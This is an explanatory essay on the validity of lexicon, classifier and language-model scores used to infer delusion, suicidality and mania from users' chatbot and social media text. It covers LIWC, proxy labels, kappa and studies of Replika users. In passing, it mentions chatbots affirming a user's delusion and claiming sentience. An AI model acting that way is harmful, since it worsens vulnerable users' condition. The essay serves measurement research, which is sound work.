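# Can word-based markers stand in for psychiatric states in AI safety metrics?

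## What is being measured, and what a valid measure would have to show

Word-based markers of psychiatric states are features of a text, or scores a program computes from it, that researchers treat as signs that the writer is delusional, suicidal or manic. Computer scientists began publishing such scores for social media posts around 2013. In 2025, after news reports and lawsuits linked AI chatbots to delusions and suicides, the same methods spread to chatbot conversations. Companies and academics now use them to infer from users' words how many are in trouble and whether a chatbot makes them worse.

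Suppose a user types "they are watching me through the site". The user could be a person with a persecutory delusion, someone in a dispute with forum moderators who do read their posts, a novelist trying out a line for a character, or someone making a common joke about targeted advertising.

An expression is what the person typed. A state is the condition they are in as they type, such as an active delusion. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that the person has a disorder, and it can stay on a medical record for life while states come and go. Someone diagnosed with schizophrenia can be well this month and make the advertising joke, while someone in a first psychotic episode has no diagnosis yet and may use the chatbot only for recipes. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) cites longitudinal studies in which people's symptoms crossed diagnostic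 thresholds from one week to the next, so a label that was right when a clinician gave it can be wrong for a message typed two weeks later.

A chat log also contains the chatbot's replies, and a score for those replies measures the chatbot's behavior, not the user's psychiatric state. A chatbot that replies "yes, they are watching you" has behaved badly whether or not the user believes it.

### What clinicians mean by delusion, suicidality and mania

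The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook of the American Psychiatric Association, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The word "fixed" is important because, according to *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, beliefs at odds with the evidence are not unusual, and mentally healthy people endorse paranoid ideas too. *Understanding delusions* lists three marks of a delusion given by the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers: the person holds it with unusual conviction, logic does not move them, and other people can see that the content is absurd or wrong. A clinician finds out about conviction and resistance to logic by asking questions, such as how sure the person is and what else could explain what they believe, but the message about the site comes with no such exchange.

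Judging the content also takes outside knowledge. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* distinguishes a delusion, which is particular to one person, from an overvalued idea, which is a rigid belief that others in the person's culture or subculture share. Its simplest advice for recognising a delusion is to look for other evidence of a psychotic disorder, such as hallucinations or disordered thought. Without such a check, the DSM wording is very broad. *I was trying to save the world*, an article on delusion-like ideas among Western Buddhist meditators, remarks that the wording could cover religious beliefs and conspiracy theories.

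*Self-Directed Violence Surveillance*, a set of uniform definitions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists "suicidality" as an unacceptable term because it merges suicidal thoughts with suicidal behaviour, which differ in frequency, causes and consequences. Research on text still uses the word. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies and classed 22 of them as studies of suicidality, some about whether a person has suicidal thoughts and others about whether the person will attempt suicide.

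CDC's *Definitions* page describes suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide, and an attempt as a non-fatal, potentially injurious act against oneself with any intent to die. Preparatory acts, such as buying a gun or writing a suicide note, fall between the two because they go beyond thought or talk. A user who drafts a note with a chatbot may therefore already have moved from ideation to behaviour. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), a validation paper for the scale of that name, lists five grades of ideation: a wish to be dead, nonspecific active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, thoughts with intent, and thoughts with both intent and a plan. The statement "I want to die" establishes the lowest grade without ruling out the higher ones. CDC also warns that people's view of their own intent can change within a few hours.

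For mania, the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, now agree on most points. According to *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* (Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler, 2020), both require a euphoric, irritable or expansive mood together with increased activity or energy, plus "several" of seven symptoms in ICD-11 and at least three in DSM-5. The seven are talkativeness or pressured speech, flight of ideas, inflated self-esteem, less need for sleep, distractibility, reckless behaviour, and a rise in sexual drive, sociability or goal-directed activity. A manic episode lasts at least a week unless treatment cuts it short. Hypomania, the milder form, requires four days in DSM-5, along with a change in functioning that is uncharacteristic of the person and that others can observe. A single excited message sent at three in the morning doesn't show how long the mood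 has lasted, and a reader who doesn't know the writer can't tell whether it is out of character.

The number of people who count as hypomanic also depends on the diagnostic manual. When Angst and colleagues applied the ICD-11 and DSM-5 definitions of a hypomanic episode to interview data from the same 475 people in Zurich, 48 met the ICD-11 definition, 15 met the DSM-5 one, and only ten met both. Anyone who claims that a text score for hypomania is accurate would therefore have to say which manual's definition they are using.

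### Reference standards, and why safety researchers work without them

Clinical researchers settle whether a person is in a given state with a reference standard, the best available assessment of it. For diagnosis, Shani and Stade give this as a structured or semi-structured interview by a clinician. For particular symptoms and their severity there are rating scales:

- The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS): a clinician rates the symptoms of schizophrenia, delusions among them, after an interview.
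- The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS): an interviewer rates a delusion by how much it preoccupies the person, how firmly they believe it, and how much distress and disruption it causes.
- The Columbia scale: an interviewer grades suicidal thoughts in the five steps above and records attempts and preparatory acts separately.
- The Young Mania Rating Scale: a clinician scores 11 items, such as mood, sleep, speech and appearance, over the previous 48 hours.

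The Young scale gives more weight to what the clinician observes than to what the patient reports, as *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* explains. It grades severity and does not diagnose. *Mood or energy/activity symptoms in bipolar mania* used a structured interview to establish that a patient was in an episode before applying the scale. A chat log provides, at best, the patient's report, with no follow-up questions.

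Researchers rarely have such assessments for the people whose chats they study. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Even this group had produced 391,562 messages, too many for the team to label by hand. Because the logs were sensitive, the team removed identifying details and will not release the full logs, which largely lacked diagnoses or mental health outcomes. A company with millions of users has the same problems on a larger scale. Shani and Stade, who argue for clinical interviews, concede that interviews are expensive and slow and that privacy often prevents access to existing records. A text score is cheap, can be computed for every message, and requires no contact with the user.

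### Three ways of scoring text

The oldest kind of measure is a lexicon, a fixed list of words sorted into categories. A program calculates the share of a text's words that fall into each category. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is the best known lexicon tool. A lexicon with a category for threat might count "watching" in the invented message, and would count it the same way for the novelist and the person with the delusion.

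A classifier is a model that learns from labelled texts to assign a label or a probability to new ones. DelusionScore, for example, comes from a classifier trained on Reddit posts. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of training texts, so the meaning of its output depends on how someone sorted those texts.

A language-model rater gets a written definition and judges whether, or how strongly, a message fits it. Moore and colleagues gave a Gemini model a definition with examples, the message in question and the three messages before it, and had it return a score from 0 to 10. For most features they counted a score of seven or more as a match, but for a few, including those about harm, they required at least nine. The earlier messages help because they may reveal that the user is writing a story, but they are less likely to show whether the moderators really are reading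 the user's posts.

Every method assigns its score to a unit, which may be a message, a conversation, a user or a whole population. Chancellor and De Choudhury counted 47 studies that made predictions about a person and 25 that scored posts and then inferred the condition of the account's owner, which is a shaky inference. In Moore and colleagues' collection, the largest log holds 121,415 messages and the smallest 125, so a percentage pooled over messages gives one participant almost a thousand times the weight of another. Their rater found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, but every participant's log showed signs of delusion because the team had left out logs without any. Population figures, such as OpenAI's estimate of how common suicidal intentions are among its users, are even further removed from the text.

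### Four tests of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for and not something else. Established instruments can fall short. Shani and Stade cite evidence that depression questionnaires may capture general distress or anxiety. A text score needs four checks, and the easiest is whether its written rules cover the clinical definition.

Moore and colleagues' rule for delusional thinking requires an apparently genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. It excludes fiction, jokes, other people's delusions and common beliefs such as astrology, though fiction and jokes can be excluded only when the context makes them recognizable. The rule does not require the belief to survive contrary evidence, which is central to the DSM definition. It also fits persecutory beliefs badly, since being watched through a website is neither impossible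 nor, for some people, unlikely. Their rule for suicidal thoughts is closer to the clinical concept, because people do type their intent and plans. However, it puts a wish to die, a plan, and serious self-harm without suicidal intent under one label, while the Columbia scale and the CDC definitions separate them.

A valid score should also agree with other measures of the same state, though agreement can be uneven even for a respected clinical instrument like the Columbia scale. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* reports that, in a study of 124 adolescents with a recent suicide attempt, the scale's severity score had a correlation of 0.80 with the suicide item on a self-report questionnaire and 0.63 with a rating by the treating doctor. In a second study, of depressed adolescents, the correlation with a different questionnaire was only 0.36. The paper also cautions that the same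 interviewers gave some of the scales it compares, which may have inflated the agreement. This problem is worse when two language models read the same message under the same definition, because they can agree by making the same mistake.

A valid measure must also separate the target state from neighbouring states. In the same adolescents, correlations between the Columbia severity score and items on sleep, appetite and energy ran from 0.02 to 0.40, well below those for the suicide items. A measure based on text must also separate the state from related topics. A delusion score should stay low for a frightened person with a real stalker, for a nurse asking about antipsychotic drugs, and for an argument about machine consciousness. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of the features they count also occur in ordinary conversations, and they do not offer their inventory as a way to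 tell delusional logs from others. Their sample contained no logs free of delusion, so they could not have tested the inventory for that purpose.

The hardest test is whether a measure agrees with a reference standard applied to the same people at about the same time. The Columbia scale's record of suicidal behaviour was compared with the judgments of an independent panel of three suicide experts. The scale detected every actual or interrupted attempt the panel identified and correctly ruled out an attempt in 96% of the other cases, although the analysis included only 22 attempts. Research on text has seldom applied this kind of test. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 33 of the 75 studies they reviewed accepted their initial labels without checking them, and that none discussed which kind of label was right for establishing construct validity.

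### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and kappa

Four counts determine how well a measure agrees with a standard. The counts below come from a check by Moore and colleagues on 280 messages, ten drawn at random for each of the 28 features in their inventory, which range from delusional thinking in the user to claims of sentience by the chatbot. Three team members read each message without seeing the model's answer, and their majority view is the standard.

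| | Readers: feature present | Readers: feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the message | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Model does not flag it | 6 | 225 | 231 |
| Total | 25 | 255 | 280 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a measure flags, here 19 of 25, or 76%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 225 of 255, or 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, here 19 of 49, or 39%. It is much lower than the other two because non-cases outnumber cases about ten to one, so wrongly flagging only 12% of them produced 30 false flags, compared with 19 correct ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity, positive predictive value would be even lower if cases were rarer.

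Plain accuracy hides this. The model agreed with the readers on 244 of 280 messages, or 87%. A program that flagged nothing at all would have agreed on 255, or 91%. Kappa corrects for agreement that chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model flagged 17.5% of the messages and the readers flagged 8.9%. If they had flagged independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 76.7% of messages, nearly all of them messages that neither flagged. They actually agreed on 87.1%, so kappa is (0.871 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767), or about 0.45. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score of the program that flags nothing.

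The human readers did not agree especially well with each other either. Their kappa on these messages, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.56. Shani and Stade write that reliability sets the upper limit of validity, so a model cannot be judged precisely against readers who often disagree. A "true case" in the table means only that at least two of three readers thought the text fitted a description, and nobody examined the writers. If a user joked about being watched through the site, and two readers and the model all took the joke for a delusion, it would count as a true positive.

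## Counting words: what lexicons capture

LIWC has more than 100 built-in word lists, called dictionaries. In an example from the program makers' page *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion. Some dictionaries contain others. Every anger word, for example, is also a negative emotion word. A word can also belong to several dictionaries, as "celebrate" does by counting towards both positive emotion and achievement.

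Two invented 20-word messages show how the arithmetic works. The first is from someone who feels low, and the second is from a novelist in good spirits.

- "I am sad all the time. I lost my job in May and I miss my old friends so much."
- "I'm not sad any more. In my new short story, a sad king says sorry to the son he lost."

Suppose the lexicon has only two categories. Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2022), in *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, print sample words for LIWC's first-person singular category (I, my, me, I'm, I've) and for its sadness category (miss, lost, sad, sorry). With those words alone, the scores are:

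| | First-person singular | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is low | I, I, my, I, my: 5/20 = 25% | sad, lost, miss: 3/20 = 15% |
| Novelist | I'm, my: 2/20 = 10% | sad, sad, sorry, lost: 4/20 = 20% |

The novelist gets the higher sadness score. LIWC counts "not" in its category for negations but doesn't link it to the "sad" that follows. The other three sadness words are about a fictional king.

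LIWC's developers acknowledge this problem and call their program "a relatively crude instrument". They give the example of "mad", which is in the anger dictionary but can also express joy ("he's mad for her"). They argue that such errors seldom matter in longer texts, because a happy writer will use several positive words and few other angry ones. That is reasonable for random errors, but it doesn't help with the novelist, whose next 10,000 words may well be about the king too.

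They also advise some scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words, which includes both messages above and presumably much of what people type to chatbots. In short texts, most categories have few or no words to count. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) examined five collections of speech from people with and without depression. In the collection with the shortest transcripts, typically about 68 words, the average participant scored zero on 43% of the categories.

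### The pronoun marker

Most of the evidence on word counts concerns depression. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* (Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues, 2025) gathered 24 reviews of outward signs of these disorders, 20 of which covered depression. The most consistent finding about language was that depressed people use more first-person words. One explanation, proposed by the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg in 1987, is that after a serious loss, such as losing a job, depressed people focus excessively on themselves, which deepens their low mood and self-blame.

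The standard estimate of the effect comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017). It pooled 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). Published and unpublished results did not differ, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the effect. The correlation did not differ by gender either, though later work has found that it does not hold in every racial group or language.

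The effect is real, and it is small. A correlation of 0.13 means that pronoun use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression (0.13² = 0.017). To see what that means for two groups, treat the correlation as a comparison between equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people and convert it into a distance between their averages, in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.26 / 0.99 ≈ 0.26

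If pronoun use follows a bell curve with the same spread in depressed and non-depressed people, two curves that far apart share about 90% of their area. In a random pair of one depressed and one non-depressed person, the depressed person will have the higher pronoun rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a marker unrelated to depression.

### Depression, loneliness and general distress

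Even that small effect may not be specific to depression. Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and found a similar correlation of 0.10 between depression and I-words. This link shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, a person's general proneness to distress, but controlling for depression did not shrink the link between negative emotionality and I-words in the same way. They concluded that I-words are better read as a sign of proneness to distress than of depression.

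Other samples also link I-words to symptoms beyond depression. *Me, myself, and I* measured I-words while people recalled a negative memory. In two of its three groups, I-words correlated more strongly with anxiety (0.55 and 0.79) than with depression (0.46 and 0.58). In the third group, patients with major depression, I-words had no relation to how severe the depression was (−0.03). *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* studied a setting closer to chatbots, a messenger counselling service for children and teenagers. It reports that heavier use of I-words went with psychiatric symptoms generally, and that female users used more I-words than male users.

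Liu and colleagues tested whether the full set of LIWC categories could separate depression from loneliness. They gave 2,986 American adults short questionnaires on both and, with the participants' consent, scored about 3.4 million of their Facebook posts. Loneliness and depression are distinct but often occur together, and scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.55. After adjustment for age and gender, 31 LIWC categories correlated with loneliness, and 27 of those also correlated with depression. These correlations ranged in size from about 0.05 to 0.16.

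So a high score in most of these categories cannot distinguish a lonely person from a depressed one. When Liu and colleagues also adjusted for depression, I-words and the anxiety, sadness and anger categories were no longer significantly linked to loneliness. A few categories still were, with lonelier people using fewer words like "we" and "our" and more words like "but", "if" and "or". Liu and colleagues caution that what remains of loneliness after adjusting for depression is hard to interpret.

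They also trained a model to predict each person's depression score from all the LIWC categories together, using more than a thousand posts per person. On people outside the training data, it did only slightly better than a model that used just age and gender. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the real scores, compared with 0.25 for age and gender. On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 27, the LIWC model missed by 4.58 points on average, and the age and gender model by 4.63.

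The model may have performed worse because the depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, while the posts covered a much longer period. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch blurs any signal from episodes that come and go. It also makes their correlations poor evidence about states, because they show how people who were depressed when they answered the questionnaire tend to write in general, rather than how a person writes while depressed.

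### The prompt decides what shows

*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (Tuck, Zhu and Thompson, 2026) tested whether the markers depend on what people are writing about. The researchers randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, with sad or happy music playing. The students also completed a questionnaire on depressive symptoms over the past week, without its question about suicidal thoughts. LIWC scored each narrative for I-words, negative tone, positive tone and words of affiliation such as "we" and "together".

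Among students who wrote about a sad event, those with more symptoms used more I-words (a correlation of 0.15) and a more negative tone (0.17). Among those who wrote about a happy event, the same correlations were −0.05 and 0.03, and neither of the other two measures was related to symptoms. The differences between the two conditions were only just statistically significant (p = 0.037 for I-words and 0.036 for negative tone), so the result needs repeating. The differences held when the researchers adjusted for how much the exercise had changed each student's mood, which suggests that the kind of event mattered more than the change in mood.

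The prompt also changed the students' average score. I-words made up 10.5% of the sad narratives and 8.3% of the happy ones, although the two groups had the same average symptom level. The standard deviation within each group was about four percentage points, so the 0.26 standard deviation gap calculated above would be about one extra I-word per hundred words. Switching the topic from happy to sad moved the score by more than twice that.

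Earlier results partly agree with those of Tuck and colleagues. *Me, myself, and I* found no significant correlation between symptoms and I-words in any group when people recalled positive memories. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 61 students describe their saddest and happiest events. For the sad event, students with depressive symptoms used "I" and similar words at a rate of 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that this difference appears only in negative narratives, but the data don't establish that, because their test for a difference between the two tasks was not significant. Students with symptoms also used negative words more often in both tasks, which Tuck and colleagues did not find.

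The setting matters as well as the mood of the story. Tackman and colleagues found the link between depression and I-words in every type of communication they examined except impersonal communication. Yeh and colleagues combined "I" and "we" into a measure of self-focus and found it slightly higher among depressed people in two sets of English interviews with a virtual interviewer. It was lower in three Chinese collections, made up of recorded tasks, clinical speech and psychiatric consultations. None of the five differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Combining the two pronouns was an odd choice, since other research links depression to more "I" and less "we". In the English interviews, "I" alone was clearly higher among depressed people, by about a third of a standard deviation.

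This is a serious problem for chatbots because people use them for so many different things. A depressed person who asks for a spreadsheet formula is writing impersonally, and their pronouns may show no sign of depression. The same person will probably use many more I-words and sad words if the chatbot asks how their week has been. If a company released a new version that asked about feelings more often, users' scores for sadness and self-focus would probably rise even if their mental health hadn't changed. A safety team that read the scores as symptoms would conclude that the new version was making people worse. The team could just as easily make the opposite error with a chatbot that steers every conversation towards cheerful subjects, because this would lower the scores of people who are still depressed.

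### Averages over many people, and readings of one

Lexicons have advantages over the methods replacing them. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone who doubts a result can look up which words produced it. Yeh and colleagues, who include Ryan Boyd, one of LIWC's developers, defend LIWC on these grounds. They point out that a language model can take account of context and negation, but that its judgements depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, and are harder to reproduce. Counting words also takes very little compute, even for millions of messages.

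Their own experiment gives little reason to use LIWC for prediction, though. They added LIWC scores to classifiers that already used modern numerical representations of speech or text, and measured performance on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives depressed and non-depressed participants equal weight. LIWC raised performance by 0.002 in one main set-up and lowered it by 0.008 in the other. The team then replaced each participant's LIWC scores with scores drawn from other participants, which should have lowered performance if a person's own word counts carried much extra information. Performance with the real scores was 0.008 higher than with the swapped ones in the first set-up and 0.001 lower in the second. The experiment used only five small collections, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Yeh and colleagues do not claim that LIWC contains no information about depression, and they recommend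 it for describing how groups of people talk.

A small effect can still be useful for describing groups. If the true gap between two groups is 0.26 standard deviations, a study needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 10,000 in each group, it could measure the gap to within about 0.03 standard deviations, because individual quirks of style largely average out.

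They don't cancel out for one person. Suppose a company flags every user whose pronoun rate is above the midpoint between the depressed and non-depressed averages. Given the overlap calculated earlier, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 55%. Among 1,000 users of whom 100 are depressed, the rule would flag about 55 of the depressed users and about 403 of the others. A flagged user would have a 12% chance of being depressed, compared with 10% for a user picked at random. Studying more people would make the company more certain of the gap between the averages, but it wouldn't make this rule more accurate.

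Collecting more text from each user helps only up to a point. It gives a steadier estimate of how often that person says "I", but some people say it often because they keep an online diary or like telling stories about themselves. Liu and colleagues had over a thousand posts per person on average, but no category they linked to both loneliness and depression correlated above 0.16 with either. Comparing people with their own earlier writing would avoid some of these differences. Tuck and colleagues suggest that therapists might track clients' language this way, alongside what the clients report, but say that researchers still need to test whether the language changes as the depression does.

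Research on AI harm already uses lexicons to measure group averages. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", referring to a companion chatbot. The researchers collected their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Among other measures, they counted LIWC's emotion words and used a lexicon of 2,357 grief-related words and phrases to score how pleasant and how intense the language of grief was. They compared the changes with those in three other groups: people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither.

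This is a sensible use of word counts, since it concerns averages over thousands of people and the comparison groups guard against trends that affect all of Reddit. The comparison groups protect less well against a change of subject. People who join a forum about AI companions have something new to write about, often a relationship, and writing about it tends to involve emotion words. An increase in those words could mean that Replika had affected its users' feelings, or only that they had found a place to discuss them. Scoring only posts on subjects that the same people wrote about before joining would help to distinguish these explanations.

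## Classifiers trained on forum membership and self-reported diagnosis

The study of Replika users also scored their posts with classifiers, which produced its most alarming result, a rise in posts that look suicidal. Unlike a lexicon, a classifier doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which words matter. But few training texts have been labeled by clinicians, so researchers tend to substitute proxy labels, such as whether the writer posted in a particular forum or announced a diagnosis online.

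Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 25 used community membership or following an account as a sign of illness, and 17 used people's own statements. Di Cara (2023) examined 119 datasets in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* and found that only 16 included independent information about whether the users had a disorder.

### What held-out accuracy measures

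Saha, Yousuf and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Discussions Predict Mental Health Consultations on College Campuses*, describe the recipe behind most of the classifiers in the Replika study:

1. Collect posts from a forum devoted to a problem and label them all as positive examples. For suicidal ideation the forum is r/SuicideWatch, where people seek support from peers.
2. Collect posts from elsewhere and label them all as negative. Saha and colleagues drew on 20 million posts from 20 popular forums, such as r/AskReddit, r/aww and r/movies.
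3. Break each post into single words and runs of two or three words, and train a model to find the weights that best separate the two piles.
4. Run the model on posts kept out of the training, and report how often it picks the right pile. These classifiers manage about 90%.

When a suicide classifier is trained on forum membership, the forum where a post appears determines its label, so no one has to judge whether the writer is suicidal. A woman who asks r/SuicideWatch how to help her brother counts as a positive example, and a suicidal man who reviews a film in r/movies counts as a negative one. Researchers built DelusionScore in much the same way.

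The held-out test therefore measures how well the model distinguishes posts from different forums, which it may do without detecting distress. Suppose the negative examples all came from r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals. A rule that labels a post suicidal if it doesn't mention an animal might catch 95 of 100 posts from r/SuicideWatch and wrongly flag 15 of 100 from r/aww, for an accuracy of 90%. It would do as well on held-out posts from the same two forums, but it would label nearly every post in a tax advice forum suicidal, because few of them mention animals.

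A wider pool of negative examples makes such a crude rule less accurate, but the classifier can still learn a post's topic instead of its writer's state. A post about therapy or a family quarrel resembles r/SuicideWatch more than r/movies, whatever the writer's condition. *Detection of Suicidality Among Opioid Users on Reddit* set up an even starker contrast by using r/jokes and r/showerthoughts, a forum for odd passing thoughts, as its examples of healthy language, so a serious tone was already a strong clue.

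Saha and colleagues applied their classifiers to 66,020 posts from the Reddit forum of a large American university. The classifiers labelled 14% of the posts as suicidal, 32% as psychotic and 42% as stressed. Students used the forum to discuss topics such as courses, housing and football, and it is hard to believe that a third of the posts reflected psychosis.

Unusually, the study did have an outside check, the university's monthly counts of mental health consultations. Adding the classifiers' output to a forecast raised the correlation between predicted and actual counts from 0.76 to 0.86. After the researchers removed trends and seasonal patterns, the scores for stress, depression, psychosis and anxiety still rose and fell with consultations, but the score for suicidal ideation did not. Saha and colleagues regard their results as evidence of construct validity but say they cannot claim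 clinical validity. The classifiers' monthly totals can follow the demand for counselling even when many of the labels on single posts are wrong.

*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) tested whether depression classifiers trained on one Reddit dataset worked on others that researchers had assembled differently. BERT, a general-purpose language model that could use any pattern in the text, often did worse on a new dataset than models restricted to the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. The paper attributes this to BERT having learned shortcuts specific to its training dataset.

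Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, report a much larger fall. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their classifiers for depression, anxiety and stress reached 0.98 on held-out posts, 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit comments, and about 0.60 on tweets. However, the labels changed along with the platform. In the new test sets, a comment that someone had tagged as angry counted as "stress", and a sad one counted as "depression". A classifier that gave a passing sad remark a low depression score would therefore have done worse on this test, even though that score would have been clinically correct.

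### Three proxies for schizophrenia, and a test on patients

Testing proxy labels properly requires people whom clinicians have assessed. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, had such people. They first trained three classifiers for schizophrenia on Twitter posts, using proxy labels from earlier research:

- **Followers:** 861 people who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers.
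- **Self-reports:** 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.
- **Checked self-reports:** 153 people whose tweets about their diagnosis looked genuine to two psychiatrists, who also read the ten posts before and the ten after. The psychiatrists' kappa was 0.81 for telling genuine reports from spurious ones.

For comparison, the team matched each group with random Twitter users who were about as active. They excluded from the comparison users anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia, so mentioning it became a clue that a user was not in the comparison group.

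The clinical data came from 88 patients, diagnosed through examinations and structured interviews, and 55 healthy controls. All gave the researchers their Facebook or Twitter archives. Ernala and colleagues trained a fourth classifier on 68 of the patients and 46 of the controls, then tested all four classifiers on the remaining 20 patients and nine controls.

| Training labels | Accuracy on data of the same kind | Accuracy on the 29 people | Patients flagged | Controls flagged |
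|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 89% | 21% | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Self-reports | 72% | 48% | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Checked self-reports | 80% | 55% | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Patients | 72% | 76% | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

Calling everyone a patient would have been right for 20 of the 29, or 69%, and all three proxy models did worse. The follower model, which had the highest accuracy on its own kind of data, did worst. Its AUC was 0.20, so it would usually give a randomly chosen control a higher score for schizophrenia than a randomly chosen patient.

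In Ernala and colleagues' study, the model trained on checked self-reports classified 16 people correctly, only two more than the model trained on unchecked ones. It also flagged 23 of the 29, and its AUC of 0.51 was no better than chance. These results are weak evidence for their conclusion that checking self-reports improves them as labels, though the conclusion may be true.

The errors help explain the failure. The follower model treated "mental", "health" and "illness" as strong signs of schizophrenia, but one healthy control had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes and had used phrases like "bad for my mental health". The model trained on checked reports counted "creepy", "hell", "jesus" and "help" towards a diagnosis, but another healthy control used these words in casual conversation and when talking about pop culture. It also missed a patient who posted mostly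 about travel and hobbies. The follower model missed a patient who swore a lot, because it had learned that swearing was typical of the comparison users.

The word "I'm" also lowered the follower model's estimate of the likelihood of schizophrenia but raised that of the model trained on patients. This is probably because the followers of a support account include charities, clinicians and relatives as well as people with the illness. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the proxy models had picked up how people write when they speak openly about schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter, which the patients seldom did. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), De Choudhury, the project's senior researcher, still attributes such gaps partly to an over-reliance on behavioural proxies.

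The test put the proxy models at an unfair disadvantage, though. They were trained on public tweets, while 99% of the posts by patients and controls came from Facebook, and most of the patients kept their accounts private. The model trained on patients was tested on the same mixture it had been trained on. The researchers checked whether the two platforms were similar enough to combine by comparing numerical summaries of their vocabulary. They accepted similarities of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls as equivalence, but when a similar comparison between the followers' tweets and the patients' posts gave 0.91, they treated it as the worst mismatch among the three proxies. The check is therefore too loose to rule out that the change of platform caused part of the fall.

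The test group also had only 29 people, so the patient model's score of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 58% and 88%. The follower model's drop from 89% to 21% is far too large to be chance, though it is unclear how much of it came from the labels and how much from the platform. Anyone choosing among the four models by their accuracy on data like their training data would have picked the one that did worst on patients.

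### Replika users and the language of r/SuicideWatch

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used classifiers trained on r/SuicideWatch, r/depression, r/anxiety and r/stress, and one for loneliness trained on annotated posts from r/lonely. All were about 90% accurate on held-out posts. The outcome for each user was the share of their posts and comments that a classifier flagged.

People who join a Replika forum may already differ from other Reddit users, so the researchers matched them with comparison users who had behaved similarly beforehand. They matched on how much people posted, their use of the 500 most common words and LIWC categories, and how often the classifiers had already flagged them. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,849 users of general chatbots, 5,657 users of voice assistants and 6,770 people who had posted about neither.

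The researchers then estimated the effect in two ways. One was the average gap between Replika users and their matched counterparts, as a percentage. The other was a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

In the table, the percentage is the matched gap and the second number is the difference-in-differences estimate. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

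| Posts flagged for | Compared with general chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with users of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | +51.9%; 1.39 | +28.3%; 0.95 | +37.7%; 0.61 |
| Loneliness | +91.0%; 0.58 | +105.9%; 0.58 | +63.3%; 0.44 |
| Depression | +6.4%; 1.28 | −4.8% (n.s.); 1.83 | +15.0%; 1.67 |
| Anxiety | +2.4% (n.s.); 0.68 | −20.3%; 0.28 (n.s.) | +9.6% (n.s.); 0.54 |

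The suicidal ideation result is consistent across all three comparisons and both methods, but the results for depression and anxiety are less so. Compared with voice assistant users, Replika users show 20% less anxiety by the matched gap, while difference-in-differences gives a slight rise that could be zero. For depression, the same comparison gives a small fall by one method and a clear rise by the other.

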